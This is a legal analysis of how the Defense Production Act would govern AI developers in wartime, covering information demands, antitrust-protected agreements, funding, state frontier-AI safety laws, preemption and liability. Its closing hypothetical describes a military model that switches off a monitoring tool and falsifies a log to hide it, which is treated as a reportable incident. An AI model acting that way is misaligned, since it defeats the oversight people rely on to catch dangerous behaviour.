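| Wait for approval before release | Nothing in section 705; perhaps Title I or export controls | Immediately for export controls, uncertain for Title I |

The accord could make section 705 more useful. If the six companies keep their promises, they will produce audit reports, records of problems and minutes of board committees. Section 705 covers such records, so a president could compel the companies to disclose them without making anyone run a new test. He might learn more from them than from a questionnaire, because the auditors would have been writing for the board and not for the government. But once companies expected such demands, their lawyers might encourage auditors to write less down.

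It is harder to say whether officials could test a model themselves under section 705. The power to inspect a company's "premises or property" could cover a data center and the weights stored in it. The government might argue that the only useful way to inspect a model is to run it, since nobody can learn much by looking at billions of numbers. A developer would reply that inspecting a machine does not include operating it for weeks at the owner's expense. A court might well order a compromise in which government experts test the model on the developer's own computers under supervision.

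Section 705 also lets a company give officials a certified copy of its records instead of bringing them the originals. This is a sensible protection for paper ledgers, but a copy of a model's weights is as useful as the original, so supplying one would not protect the model and could create a serious security problem. A developer would want to argue instead that section 705 covers information about the weights but not the weights themselves. That seems the more natural reading, since the section is about collecting information, not acquiring a working product.

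Making the 30-day review compulsory would be the most difficult step under the Act. Section 705 would let the president find out when a developer planned to release a model, but not order a delay. Trump's disclaimer of licensing would not be a great obstacle, because it limits only one section of an executive order that a president can replace at any time. But the president would still need statutory authority to make the review compulsory. A developer could object to a priority order for early access on the ground that it did not yet supply the model, and Commerce's rules allow allocation only to address a supply problem.

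The government would still begin a war better prepared than it was in 2023. It should have classified tests of hacking ability, a procedure for handling unreleased models and some experience of working with developers on early access. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that Trump's order builds much of what a workable mandatory system would need, although the order rules out such a system. If Congress wanted compulsory reviews in wartime, it could pass a short bill adding a legal duty to the existing framework. Congress should also publish the criteria and add a right of appeal, which officials might consider unnecessary in an emergency.

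### Who would see the reports

Section 705 keeps confidential reports from the public but does not specify which officials may read them. Starting in 1953, the section barred other agencies from seeing information that the Office of Price Stabilization had collected during the Korean War, although the Justice Department could use it when necessary and Congress could obtain it. Congress deleted this rule in 1992. The current text forbids officials to "publish or disclose" confidential information without specifying whether giving it to another department counts as disclosure. Even if it does, the president can lift the ban by determining that secrecy would harm the national defense.

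In a war, then, a developer should assume that anything it reports to Commerce could reach the Pentagon. A report written for safety purposes would be very useful to officials planning military orders, because it would list unreleased models, show what they could do, give the location and size of the largest clusters and identify who held the weights. Commerce wrote in 2024 that the government needed such information to ensure that models were available to the defense industry. An official with these reports could write a much more precise priority order or decide whose chips to reallocate.

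The red-team results could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer found that an unreleased model could break into power-company networks, and reported this as a reason to delay its release. Civilian officials might consider the model dangerous, but the Pentagon might want to use it as a weapon against China. The report could then lead the Pentagon to use the model sooner, with fewer safeguards. A company that foresaw this might test less or describe its results vaguely, and the government would then know less about the models it most needed to understand.

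Under the June order, the NSA decides which models the review covers, and it belongs to the Pentagon, which is also a customer for those models. Commerce has only a consulting role. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The memorandum also requires the models to be reliable and controllable, so the two aims need not conflict. Still, an agency under pressure to win a war might find it hard to tell its own commanders that a promising model needed another month of testing.

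Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because attackers can use test results to decide which models to steal and what to do with them, and a central collection of such reports would be an obvious target for Chinese intelligence. The Congressional Research Service raised the same concern about the information that federal agencies will gather under the June order. But secrecy would also prevent independent researchers from checking a developer's account of its tests. State officials would have to rely on what they could get under their own reporting laws, and the accord would not help, because it sends audit findings to a company's own board.

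Congress could reduce the conflict by deciding in advance who receives which information. It could send full test results to a civilian office that doesn't buy models, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, give the Pentagon only what it needs to use a model safely, and guarantee a few members of Congress access to everything. A president who believed that an unreleased model could win the war would still find a way to learn about it, but he would have to ask openly within the government, and a safety official would have a chance to explain the test results.

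## Agreements among competitors and federal funding

Section 705 lets the government collect information from companies. Section 708 lets rival companies share information and coordinate on a defense need under government supervision. Some of that cooperation is risky under antitrust law, which forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. For a criminal violation, a company can be fined up to $100 million and an executive can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Private plaintiffs can also sue for triple their losses.

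### How a voluntary agreement takes effect

Under section 708, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the president must first identify circumstances that "may pose a direct threat" to the country's defense or to the programs that prepare for it. The word "may" makes this finding easy to reach. Congress added the requirement in 1975 and gave antitrust officials a much larger role, so that agreements would have "the least possible anti-competitive impact", according to papers on the bill at the Ford Library.

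The president can delegate the rest to a Senate-confirmed official, called the sponsor. At least ten days before approaching companies, the sponsor must consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for antitrust enforcement. The sponsor also needs a published set of procedures and the attorney general's permission to approach the companies. The eCFR's *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* contains general procedures from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The Energy Department wrote its own for nuclear companies in 2025, in the eCFR's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act*, and Commerce could do the same for AI.

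The sponsor chairs the meetings at which companies draft an agreement, and antitrust officials attend. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a verbatim transcript. Anyone interested may attend unless the sponsor closes the meeting to protect classified information, trade secrets or material that another law keeps confidential. A sponsor would surely close a meeting about how spies might steal model weights.

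Before the agreement takes effect, the sponsor must certify that it is necessary and send a copy to Congress. The attorney general must also find in writing that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose. The companies carry out the agreement through "plans of action", which need the same approvals. A federal employee attends every meeting, and the companies keep their records, including related messages to others in the industry, for five years.

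An agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. The attorney general or the sponsor can change or end it at any time, and a company can leave by giving written notice. If an attack damages critical infrastructure, the president can personally determine that a particular agreement is necessary, which lets the sponsor skip the ten-day consultation. The sponsor still seems to need the attorney general's approval.

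### What the legal protection covers

A participant can still face an antitrust suit, but it has a defense under federal and state law. To use it, the participant must prove that it followed the rules, that its action fell within the agreement and that the government actively supervised the agreement. It loses the defense if the other side shows that it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

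Another defense covers breach of contract, if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out an agreement during an emergency. Suppose several developers agreed in wartime to hold back their next models for two months while they fixed a security hole they shared. If a customer with a contract for one of those models sued, the developer could raise this defense, but it would still have to limit the customer's losses as far as it could.

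Neither defense excuses a company from an AI safety law. The antitrust defense applies only to agreements that have gone through the section 708 process, so signing the September accord at the White House did not give the six companies antitrust protection.

### Medical supplies in the pandemic

FEMA's August 2020 *Voluntary Agreement, Manufacture and Distribution of Critical Healthcare Resources* let companies coordinate the production and delivery of medical goods with the government. FEMA explained that participants discussed supply chains, manufacturing capacity and "pricing considerations". Competitors would normally be very wary of discussing pricing with each other.

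The agreement was slow to produce anything. President Trump declared a national emergency in March 2020, but FEMA (2020) activated the plan of action for protective equipment only in December. FEMA (2021) announced four more plans the following May, for goods such as test kits and drugs. FEMA (2022) reports that officials were still calling meetings in spring 2022 to set priorities and identify gaps in information. Any particular increase in supply is hard to attribute to the agreement because the government was also buying and financing many of the same goods.

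The Energy Department's agreement on nuclear fuel also took months. In May 2025, Trump ordered the department to seek one. The Justice Department announced in April 2026 that it had approved a revised version and its plans of action (*Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary Agreement*). An AI developer can release several models in the eleven months between the order and that announcement.

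### Munitions and the war with Iran

The war with Iran ran down American stocks of missiles and interceptors. On June 11, 2026, Trump made the finding that section 708 requires, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register (2026). He cited limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and parts with long lead times, and delegated to Defense Secretary Hegseth the power to make agreements. Solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems were among the tightest bottlenecks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

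Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said of the plan that he wanted suppliers to "communicate and work together, essentially collude", as Roque (2026) reported in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*. If three makers of rocket motors depended on the same supplier of ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel, and privately divided up that supplier's output, they would look like a cartel. Under an approved agreement, they could tell each other and the Pentagon what they needed and work out whose motors should come first. Cadenazzi also wanted to include makers of electronics and tires, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026).

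No munitions agreement under section 708 appears to have taken effect by early December. The attorney general had to publish a finding first, and none seems to have appeared. About fifteen months after Cadenazzi began work on the idea in September 2025, the effort had produced a presidential finding and a plan.

In the meantime, the Pentagon pressed companies directly. Trump met munitions makers in late June while officials pushed them to raise output (Stone, 2026, *Trump meets munitions makers amid push to replenish weapons stockpiles*). In August the Pentagon gave contractors 21 days to submit plans for faster production (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon gives industry 21 days to submit plans*), but it had not disclosed those plans by late September (Oliverio, 2026, *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*). It also signed framework agreements with Boeing and RTX to make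 more SM-3 interceptors (Edwards, 2026, *DOW, Boeing & RTX Sign SM-3 Missile Production Agreements*). A deal between the government and one supplier needs no antitrust protection, and it may be easier to arrange quickly than an agreement among competitors.

The June finding concerns munitions, so an agreement on AI would need a new finding. A president at war with China could write one in a paragraph, but the months of meetings and approvals that follow would be much harder to shorten.

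### What AI developers can already do together

Developers need section 708 less than they sometimes suggest. Courts judge most cooperation between competitors by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, and cooperation on safety usually has clear benefits. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. The same year, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Sharing test results becomes legally riskier when they reveal what a rival will release and when.

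A common security standard for model weights would also usually be lawful if the companies wrote it fairly. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. The Supreme Court held that they were not exempt from antitrust law. Developers would face a similar risk if they wrote a standard that only they could meet, then persuaded cloud companies not to rent chips to anyone else.

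A 1984 law gives pooled safety research some protection by requiring courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and letting companies that register a project avoid triple damages. But companies can also use pooling to avoid competing on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research program to slow the introduction of pollution controls, and they settled the case.

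A joint limit on training is far riskier legally, because a court could treat it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Good intentions might not protect the developers. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it rested on the premise that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers who argued that competition was making AI unsafe would have to explain why their case was different.

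| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk today | What section 708 could add | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing results on dangerous capabilities | Usually low | Protection for discussing unreleased models and release dates | Make a company run tests or report them candidly |
| Common security standards | Low to moderate | Protection for a joint refusal to supply insecure developers | Bind a developer that stays out |
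| Pooled safety research | Usually low | Protection for dividing research topics among rivals | Make anyone use the results |
| Joint limit on training | High | A defense while the agreement lasts | Stop a member from leaving or an outsider from going further |

For the first three, a Justice Department letter saying that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan might be enough, and companies can already ask for one. Such a letter does not stop private lawsuits, so a cautious company would still prefer a section 708 agreement.

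### The limits proposed in November 2026

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only by showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words.

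Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought relying on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

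Publishing one's own figures, as Kaplan did, carries little antitrust risk. A binding limit on training would be a good candidate for section 708, which has been broad enough to cover one since 2009. Before then, an agreement had to serve preparedness programs and the expansion of production. Congress replaced that wording with a general reference to the national defense, but FEMA and Energy Department rules still describe agreements largely in the old terms. Because a limit on training would not expand production, Commerce would be wise to write new rules before sponsoring such an agreement.

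The attorney general's finding would be harder to make. If sharing test results, or letting each developer set its own limit, would protect the country about as well, a joint limit would not meet the statute's standard. Kaplan's objections therefore matter legally as well as technically, because a limit that developers can easily game would restrict competition without improving safety much. A better measure would probably combine several tests of dangerous abilities, though this would lead to more arguments about what to include.

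Someone would also have to decide whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for it to pass a limit. The other developers would have an obvious motive to refuse permission. A government official would be a safer choice and would help satisfy the active supervision requirement, but would need access to the models and enough expertise to judge them.

Even an approved limit would depend on companies choosing to keep it. If five developers signed and a sixth did not, the sixth could train a more capable model, and the others might then give notice that they were withdrawing and do the same. The government could make joining more attractive, as the Pentagon's sealift agreement does by giving participating shipping companies priority for military cargo in peacetime. A similar offer of contracts or scarce chips might persuade a reluctant developer to join, though with enough pressure the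 agreement would no longer be meaningfully voluntary.

A war with China would make all this harder, because the agreement would not bind Chinese developers and a president who wanted a better model could have the attorney general end it immediately. The most plausible wartime limit would be narrow and temporary, and the Pentagon would have its own reasons to want it. For example, companies could promise each other not to train past a certain level until each had protected its weights from Chinese spies.

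### Agreements for speed, or against smaller rivals

Officials would be more likely to use section 708 to speed up AI development. The munitions and nuclear agreements are both meant to increase supply, and a wartime AI agreement modeled on them might let developers pool their chips, data and training methods to build one model for the armed forces. The attorney general and the FTC would have to monitor the agreement for harm to competition, but section 708 does not require anyone to monitor its effects on safety. An agreement that pooled capabilities research could also leave fewer independent teams able to notice that something had gone wrong.

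Pooling would have one advantage for safety, because companies building a model together have less reason to rush tests to beat each other. They would still be racing China, however, and in wartime that pressure might matter most.

Smaller companies have some protection, because participants must be "reasonably representative" of the industry and antitrust officials can order changes. But large developers would have the most staff to send to the meetings, and the sponsor would probably close many of the meetings for security reasons. Suppose the agreed standard cost each developer $200 million a year. A company with revenue in the tens of billions could easily afford this, but a startup might have to stop training advanced models. If the startup could not protect its weights, that might be the right result in a war, but it would be better for competition if the government helped pay for the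 protection.

### Paying for security and testing

Title III's loans, purchases and subsidies are one way to do that. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included about $30.4 billion for the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service, with $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. By comparison, Congress had provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act's activities since fiscal year 2020, $10 billion of it for the pandemic. In early December the government was still running on stopgap funding, and Congress had not approved the $30.4 billion.

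To spend some of this money on AI safety, the president would normally have to make the Title III findings about secure data-center equipment or testing capacity. It should be easy to show that such equipment or capacity is essential to national defense. Roll Call reported that the administration has set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, and protecting model weights from a wartime enemy is much more closely connected to defense. It would be harder to show that the largest developers need help, since they could afford better security themselves. Officials could argue that a company will spend enough to protect its own profits but too little to protect the country, since it would not suffer most of the harm if China stole a model.

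A government promise to buy would suit testing, because testing companies could hire staff and rent chips with some confidence that the work would arrive. Buying 40 independent evaluations a year at $2 million each would cost $80 million a year, less than 0.3 percent of the Pentagon's request. That is above the $50 million threshold at which Title III purchases need authorization from Congress. The president could waive that requirement, as he waived section 303 requirements for the Pentagon in the Federal Register's *Presidential Waiver of Statutory Requirements Pursuant to Section 303* (2026). However, the main House bill would raise the threshold to $100 million, replace the authorization with notice to Congress and abolish the waiver.

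Attaching safety conditions to the money would carry much less legal risk than attaching them to a compulsory order, because a developer could turn the money down. A loan for secure servers could require regular break-in tests, for example, and a contract for evaluations could require the results to go to a civilian agency. But the defense secretary manages the Act's fund, and he may prefer to spend it on weapons. The House bill would give that job to the Treasury secretary and create a subcommittee on emerging technology that would consider AI. Neither change would guarantee money for testing, so Congress would do better to set aside a specific amount.

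The government might also ask for shares in return for its money. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in the mining company MP Materials, which cited section 303 as the legal authority for the purchase. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press 2026) argues that the likely legal justifications for such stakes are unsound. A stake in a frontier AI developer would also create a conflict of interest, because the government would profit from faster releases while deciding whether the company's models were safe enough to release.

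## What happens when a wartime order conflicts with an AI safety law

Three states impose the most detailed safety duties on American AI developers, and a wartime order could easily conflict with those duties. For example, a state might require a developer to finish the tests it has promised when the Pentagon wants the model next week. The federal order would usually prevail, but it would displace less of the state's law than a developer might assume.

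### What the three state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both take effect on January 1, 2027, although developers have until 2028 to meet the Illinois act's framework and audit rules. All three laws use the "same core regulatory template", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

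The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws mainly address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

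| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Yes | Yes | From January 2028 |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Warn an authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
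| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year from January 2028 |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Not in this law | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The New York legislature replaced the original text of the state's law in 2026, and the new version has no section banning retaliation against employees, though New York's general whistleblower law still applies. Some summaries of the law, including one in the National Law Review, describe such a ban.

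None of the three laws sets a passing score for a model or lets officials block a release. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalize it for not following it. A developer must therefore test for as long as it promised, whether that is four weeks or two days. It can change that promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

### Exemptions for federal and military work

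No state exempts military models as a class. California comes closest, because its law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal entity. A rated order that a developer has accepted from the Pentagon is such a contract, so a contracting officer could suspend particular California duties by writing terms that contradict them. For example, a ten-day delivery date might suspend a developer's promise to test for four weeks, and a clause forbidding any mention of the purchase might suspend the duty to publish a report.

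California's exemption requires neither a war nor compulsion, so the Pentagon and a willing developer could agree in peacetime to contract terms that trigger it. It would probably not cover an order from a private defense contractor, which is not a federal entity, or an allocation directive from the Commerce Department, which is not a contract. New York and Illinois have no equivalent clause.

All three states exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so a developer does not have to assess the harm its model might do in a lawful American military operation. But the laws also list a loss of control that causes death or injury as a critical safety incident, without repeating the exclusion. If operators lost control of a military model and it killed someone, the developer would probably have to report it even if the operation was lawful.

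To protect national security or comply with federal law, developers may also redact their published framework and the reports that accompany new models. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. This permission does not cover incident reports, which go privately to state officials.

State duties would weaken further if the Pentagon itself obtained the weights and modified the model. New York and Illinois regulate only private persons and organizations, so retraining a model would not make the Pentagon a regulated developer.

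### When federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Judges find a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law seriously obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

Impossibility is hard to prove if a company could have complied with both federal and state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug company argued that federal labeling rules prevented it from giving the stronger warning that state law required. The Supreme Court disagreed because the company could have strengthened the warning on its own. If a developer blamed a federal order for its failure to run tests, a state could similarly argue that the developer could have revised its framework before delivering the model.

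The Pentagon would have a better chance arguing that a state law was an obstacle. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business in Burma, because it interfered with the discretion Congress had given the president over sanctions. The Defense Production Act also gives the president broad discretion. If a state tried to fine a developer for delivering a model on the date in a priority order, a judge would probably find that the state law was an obstacle to the order.

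A state rule is not an obstacle merely because it makes a military purchase less convenient. In the wartime case *Penn Dairies v. Milk Control Commission* (1943), the Court let Pennsylvania apply its minimum milk prices to a dairy that supplied an Army camp. Congress had not clearly exempted such sales, and the justices would not assume it had meant to. A rule that requires a few hours of paperwork from a developer is more like the milk prices than the Burma law.

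New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that a state could not require a contractor to get a state license before building on an Air Force base, because the federal government had already chosen the contractor. By the same reasoning, a state could not stop a developer from carrying out a military order because it hadn't filed the statement, though the state could probably still require it to file.

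To preempt state law, an order must also be lawful. If a court held that the Act did not authorize forced retraining, an order to retrain a model would not preempt any state law.

### What section 707 adds

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act could protect a developer that breaks an AI safety law to comply with a wartime order. According to the U.S. Code, nobody is liable "for damages or penalties" for an act or omission "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later declares the order invalid. A developer that obeys first and sues afterward therefore takes less risk than one that refuses.

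The easiest cases involve customers. If a DX-rated order diverted chips that a developer had promised to a hospital, the hospital could not collect damages for the delay. The word "penalties" should also cover the civil fines in the three state laws, at least where the order caused the violation.

Lawyers are less sure how much further the protection goes. Bloomberg Law's *Litigation Risks Related to the Defense Production Act* (2020) advised manufacturers that its extent "remains uncertain", and the law firm Reed Smith's *Summary of Selected Provisions of DPA* (2020) called it "limited protection". Much depends on how judges read "indirectly". Suppose a developer has ten days to deliver a model and spends all ten on performance, running no safety tests even though it had the staff and chips for several days of testing. If the model later injures someone, the developer could say that it was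 rushing to comply with the order. The victim could reply that the order set a deadline and the developer chose what to skip. The victim seems to have the better argument, because the order did not make the developer skip tests it had time to run.

Section 707 also does not repeal any law, so a state could still enforce its own law for the developer's other models and customers, and for the same model once the order no longer prevented compliance. The section protects against damages and penalties but does not mention injunctions, so a developer would have to rely on preemption to stop a court from ordering it to comply with state law.

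Preemption applies only to state and local law, so violations of other federal laws raise a separate question. Section 708 expressly rules out antitrust immunity under the Act, except within an approved voluntary agreement. The Act has no similar rule for privacy or export control. A developer could argue that section 707 covers penalties under those laws because its text does not distinguish between state and federal law. But a judge would be reluctant to conclude that Congress had let officials authorize federal crimes by purchase order. If an order required help with surveillance that federal wiretap law forbids, the surveillance would still be illegal.

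### The 2020 order on meat plants

In April 2020, federal officials tried to use the Act against state health rules. Coronavirus outbreaks had closed some of the country's largest meat plants, in some cases because state or local authorities insisted. On April 28, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13917* (Federal Register, 2020), warning that such closures threatened the national meat supply. He gave the secretary of agriculture the president's Title I powers over food and told him to "take all appropriate action" to ensure that processors kept operating under federal health guidance.

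Trump's executive order on meat processing plants did not itself require any plant to stay open, although a senior official told ABC News that it "mandates that critical food supply operations stay open" (Faulders, 2020, *Trump signs executive order to keep meat processing plants open*). The order delegated power to a cabinet secretary who could have required plants to stay open but never did, according to a summary of *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* by Midpage, a legal research service.

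Federal agencies nevertheless treated the order as a limit on the states. On the day Trump signed it, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Statement of Enforcement Policy* (2020) said that, because he had invoked the Act, nothing in the federal guidance should suggest that state and local authorities could close a plant or make it follow different procedures. The department did not expect to cite companies that followed the guidance, and asked them to document any measures they considered infeasible. If workers sued, it would consider supporting the company in court, or supporting the workers if the company had not tried in good faith to comply. The statement interpreted health guidance and did not claim that the Act itself had canceled any state's health laws.

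The meat industry helped shape the order. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Now to Get Rid of Those Pesky Health Departments!* (2022), a House staff report, found that Tyson's lawyers had drafted a proposed version and that the final order adopted its themes. Companies had warned of a meat shortage, but the report called the warnings "flimsy if not outright false". Fortune's *Trump officials, meat companies knew workers were at risk for COVID-19* (2022) recounts that Agriculture Department officials then tried to use the order to prevent state and local shutdowns. Tyson replied that it had worked closely with state and local officials and both administrations, and Smithfield said it had spent more than $900 million protecting workers.

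At the five largest meatpacking companies, more than 59,000 workers caught the virus in the pandemic's first year and at least 269 died. The death count covers March 1, 2020 to February 1, 2021, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Packers called out for COVID response*, so it includes some deaths from before the order. The House report also cites a study that associated meat plants with 236,000 to 310,000 cases by late July 2020, mostly through spread into nearby communities. These figures don't show how many people would have lived if Trump had not signed the order, but they do show how serious the danger was when federal officials discouraged states from imposing stricter rules.

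### How courts treated Tyson's defense

When families of dead workers sued Tyson in Iowa's state courts, the company tried to move the cases to federal court. In one case, Tyson Foods' *Joint Notice of Removal* (2020) argued that the company had acted at the direction of a federal officer and that the suit raised substantial issues under the Defense Production Act. A district court sent the cases back to state court. Public Citizen, which represented the families on appeal, reports that the district court also held that the Act did not preempt their state-law claims.

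In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods, Inc* (2021), the Eighth Circuit affirmed the return to state court. According to Midpage's *Hus Buljic v. Tyson Foods*, the court treated the government's requests to keep working as encouragement, not directives. Trump had signed his order only after the infections in the case. In similar Texas cases, the Fifth Circuit called the order the government's "most overt act" to keep plants open, but it also sent the families' claims back to state court. California, New York and Illinois were among 18 states that supported the families in the Iowa litigation, according to a brief from the California Attorney General. Any of the three would probably resist an equally broad claim from an AI developer.

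The decisions mainly concerned which court should hear the cases, so they did not settle how far section 707 protects a company from damages. Their timing also weakens them as precedents, because the Iowa district court suggested that Tyson might qualify for federal court once Trump had issued his order. In Law360's *Tyson Asks 8th Circ. To Keep COVID-19 Suits In Fed. Court*, a government-contracts lawyer said that informal directions could be enough in a crisis. That view has some support from a 1976 case in which the Fifth Circuit accepted that informal government pressure to put Vietnam War orders first could excuse an aircraft maker's late deliveries to Eastern Air Lines.

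Still, a developer would be unwise to skip its safety duties just because a president had urged the AI industry to help win the war. It should ask for a written order that specifies the product and the date. The more precise the order, the easier it is to show that complying with it caused a violation, and to see which safety duties the developer could have met anyway.

### Who pays when the product causes harm

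The makers of Agent Orange paid $180 million to settle claims over a herbicide the government had formally ordered. Several chemical companies supplied it during the Vietnam War through contracts under the Act that specified its composition. Veterans later sued, blaming a toxic contaminant, dioxin, for cancers and other illnesses. The companies settled in 1984 without admitting liability.

Two of them, Hercules and Wm. T. Thompson, then asked the government to reimburse them. Hercules had paid almost $18.8 million toward the settlement. In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 against both companies. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that section 707 provides "immunity, not indemnity." It may give a company a defense against a lawsuit, but it does not oblige the government to pay if the company loses or settles. The Court also found no implied promise of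 reimbursement in the contracts, partly because federal law generally bars officials from making open-ended financial commitments. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented because he thought the companies should have a chance to prove that the government had, in effect, promised to bear the risk when it compelled them to make the product.

An AI developer should ask for a written promise of indemnity before it delivers a risky model. A 1958 law lets the president authorize such promises for defense contracts involving unusually hazardous risks. But a developer under a ten-day order would have little time to negotiate one, and it could not refuse the order merely because the government declined to offer one.

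Some Agent Orange manufacturers had more success with the government contractor defense, which judges developed separately from the Act. The Supreme Court set out its modern form in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward. A supplier of military equipment can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. Judges used an earlier version of the defense to reject claims by veterans who had stayed out of the 1984 settlement. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied the *Boyle* test to later claims and again ruled for the manufacturers.

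The government contractor defense would be harder to apply to a modified AI model. A chemical formula or a drawing of a hatch specifies exactly what to make, but an instruction to make a model "refuse less" leaves the developer to choose the training data and method, and nobody can fully predict the result. If the model then did something the Pentagon had never considered, the developer would struggle to show that it had followed a reasonably precise specification.

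The duty to warn could improve safety, because a developer that wants the legal defense has a reason to tell the Pentagon about every danger it finds. But the developer only has to report dangers it knows about, so a cynical company might choose not to look for them. State testing and reporting rules partly correct this, which is one reason to keep as many of them as possible in force during a war.

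### An invented example: a modified model in ten days

Suppose it is March 2028, the United States is at war with China, and all three state laws are fully in force. The Pentagon places a DX-rated order, due in ten days, for a version of a developer's leading model that accepts military requests the public version refuses. Assume the developer has accepted the order, and leave aside whether the Act could have forced it to retrain the model. The developer's framework promises 28 days of testing for any substantially modified model, but retraining takes six days, which leaves only four for tests.

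The testing promise is the only state duty that the developer clearly can't keep as written. It can't finish 28 days of tests in four days unless more chips would speed them up. The developer's safest course is to amend its framework before delivery to allow shorter tests for urgent federal orders, and to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. If it doesn't amend the framework in time, it can rely on California's exemption for federal contracts, and on preemption and section 707 in New York and Illinois. A state could reply that the developer could have made the amendment, but few judges would approve a large fine for meeting a wartime deadline.

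Even then, the order would not excuse the developer from all testing. The developer would still have four days, and its framework may include promises it can keep in that time, such as checking whether the model will help someone make a biological weapon.

The developer must still publish a report before or when it delivers the model, because selling the model to the Pentagon for use counts as deploying it. The report covers basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and summarizes the risk assessments and their results. A competent employee could write it in a day or two, and the developer could redact whatever would help China. The developer can't claim to have run 28 days of tests if it hasn't, because all three states forbid materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Meeting a delivery date doesn't require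 such a statement. Publication would become impossible only if a valid federal secrecy order forbade the developer to reveal that the model existed.

The developer must also still report critical safety incidents. Suppose that on day seven engineers discover that the model has switched off a monitoring tool and falsified a log to hide it, outside any test designed to provoke such behavior. If this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, it is a critical safety incident. The developer must report it to New York and Illinois by day ten, the day of delivery, but has until day 22 to report it to California, by which time soldiers might have been using the model for almost two weeks.

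A report to New York or Illinois would not stop the delivery, because neither state can block it. The required statement is short, and the developer could probably describe the behavior without revealing anything classified. If it couldn't, it would have to rely on federal secrecy law to omit those details, since the states' redaction rules do not cover incident reports. State officials may forward reports to the federal government, so a warning sent to Illinois could reach a federal safety agency that the Pentagon had not told. The developer should also warn the Pentagon. After delivery, the developer might have few incidents to report, because it must report only those it discovers and may not be able to see what happens on a classified network.

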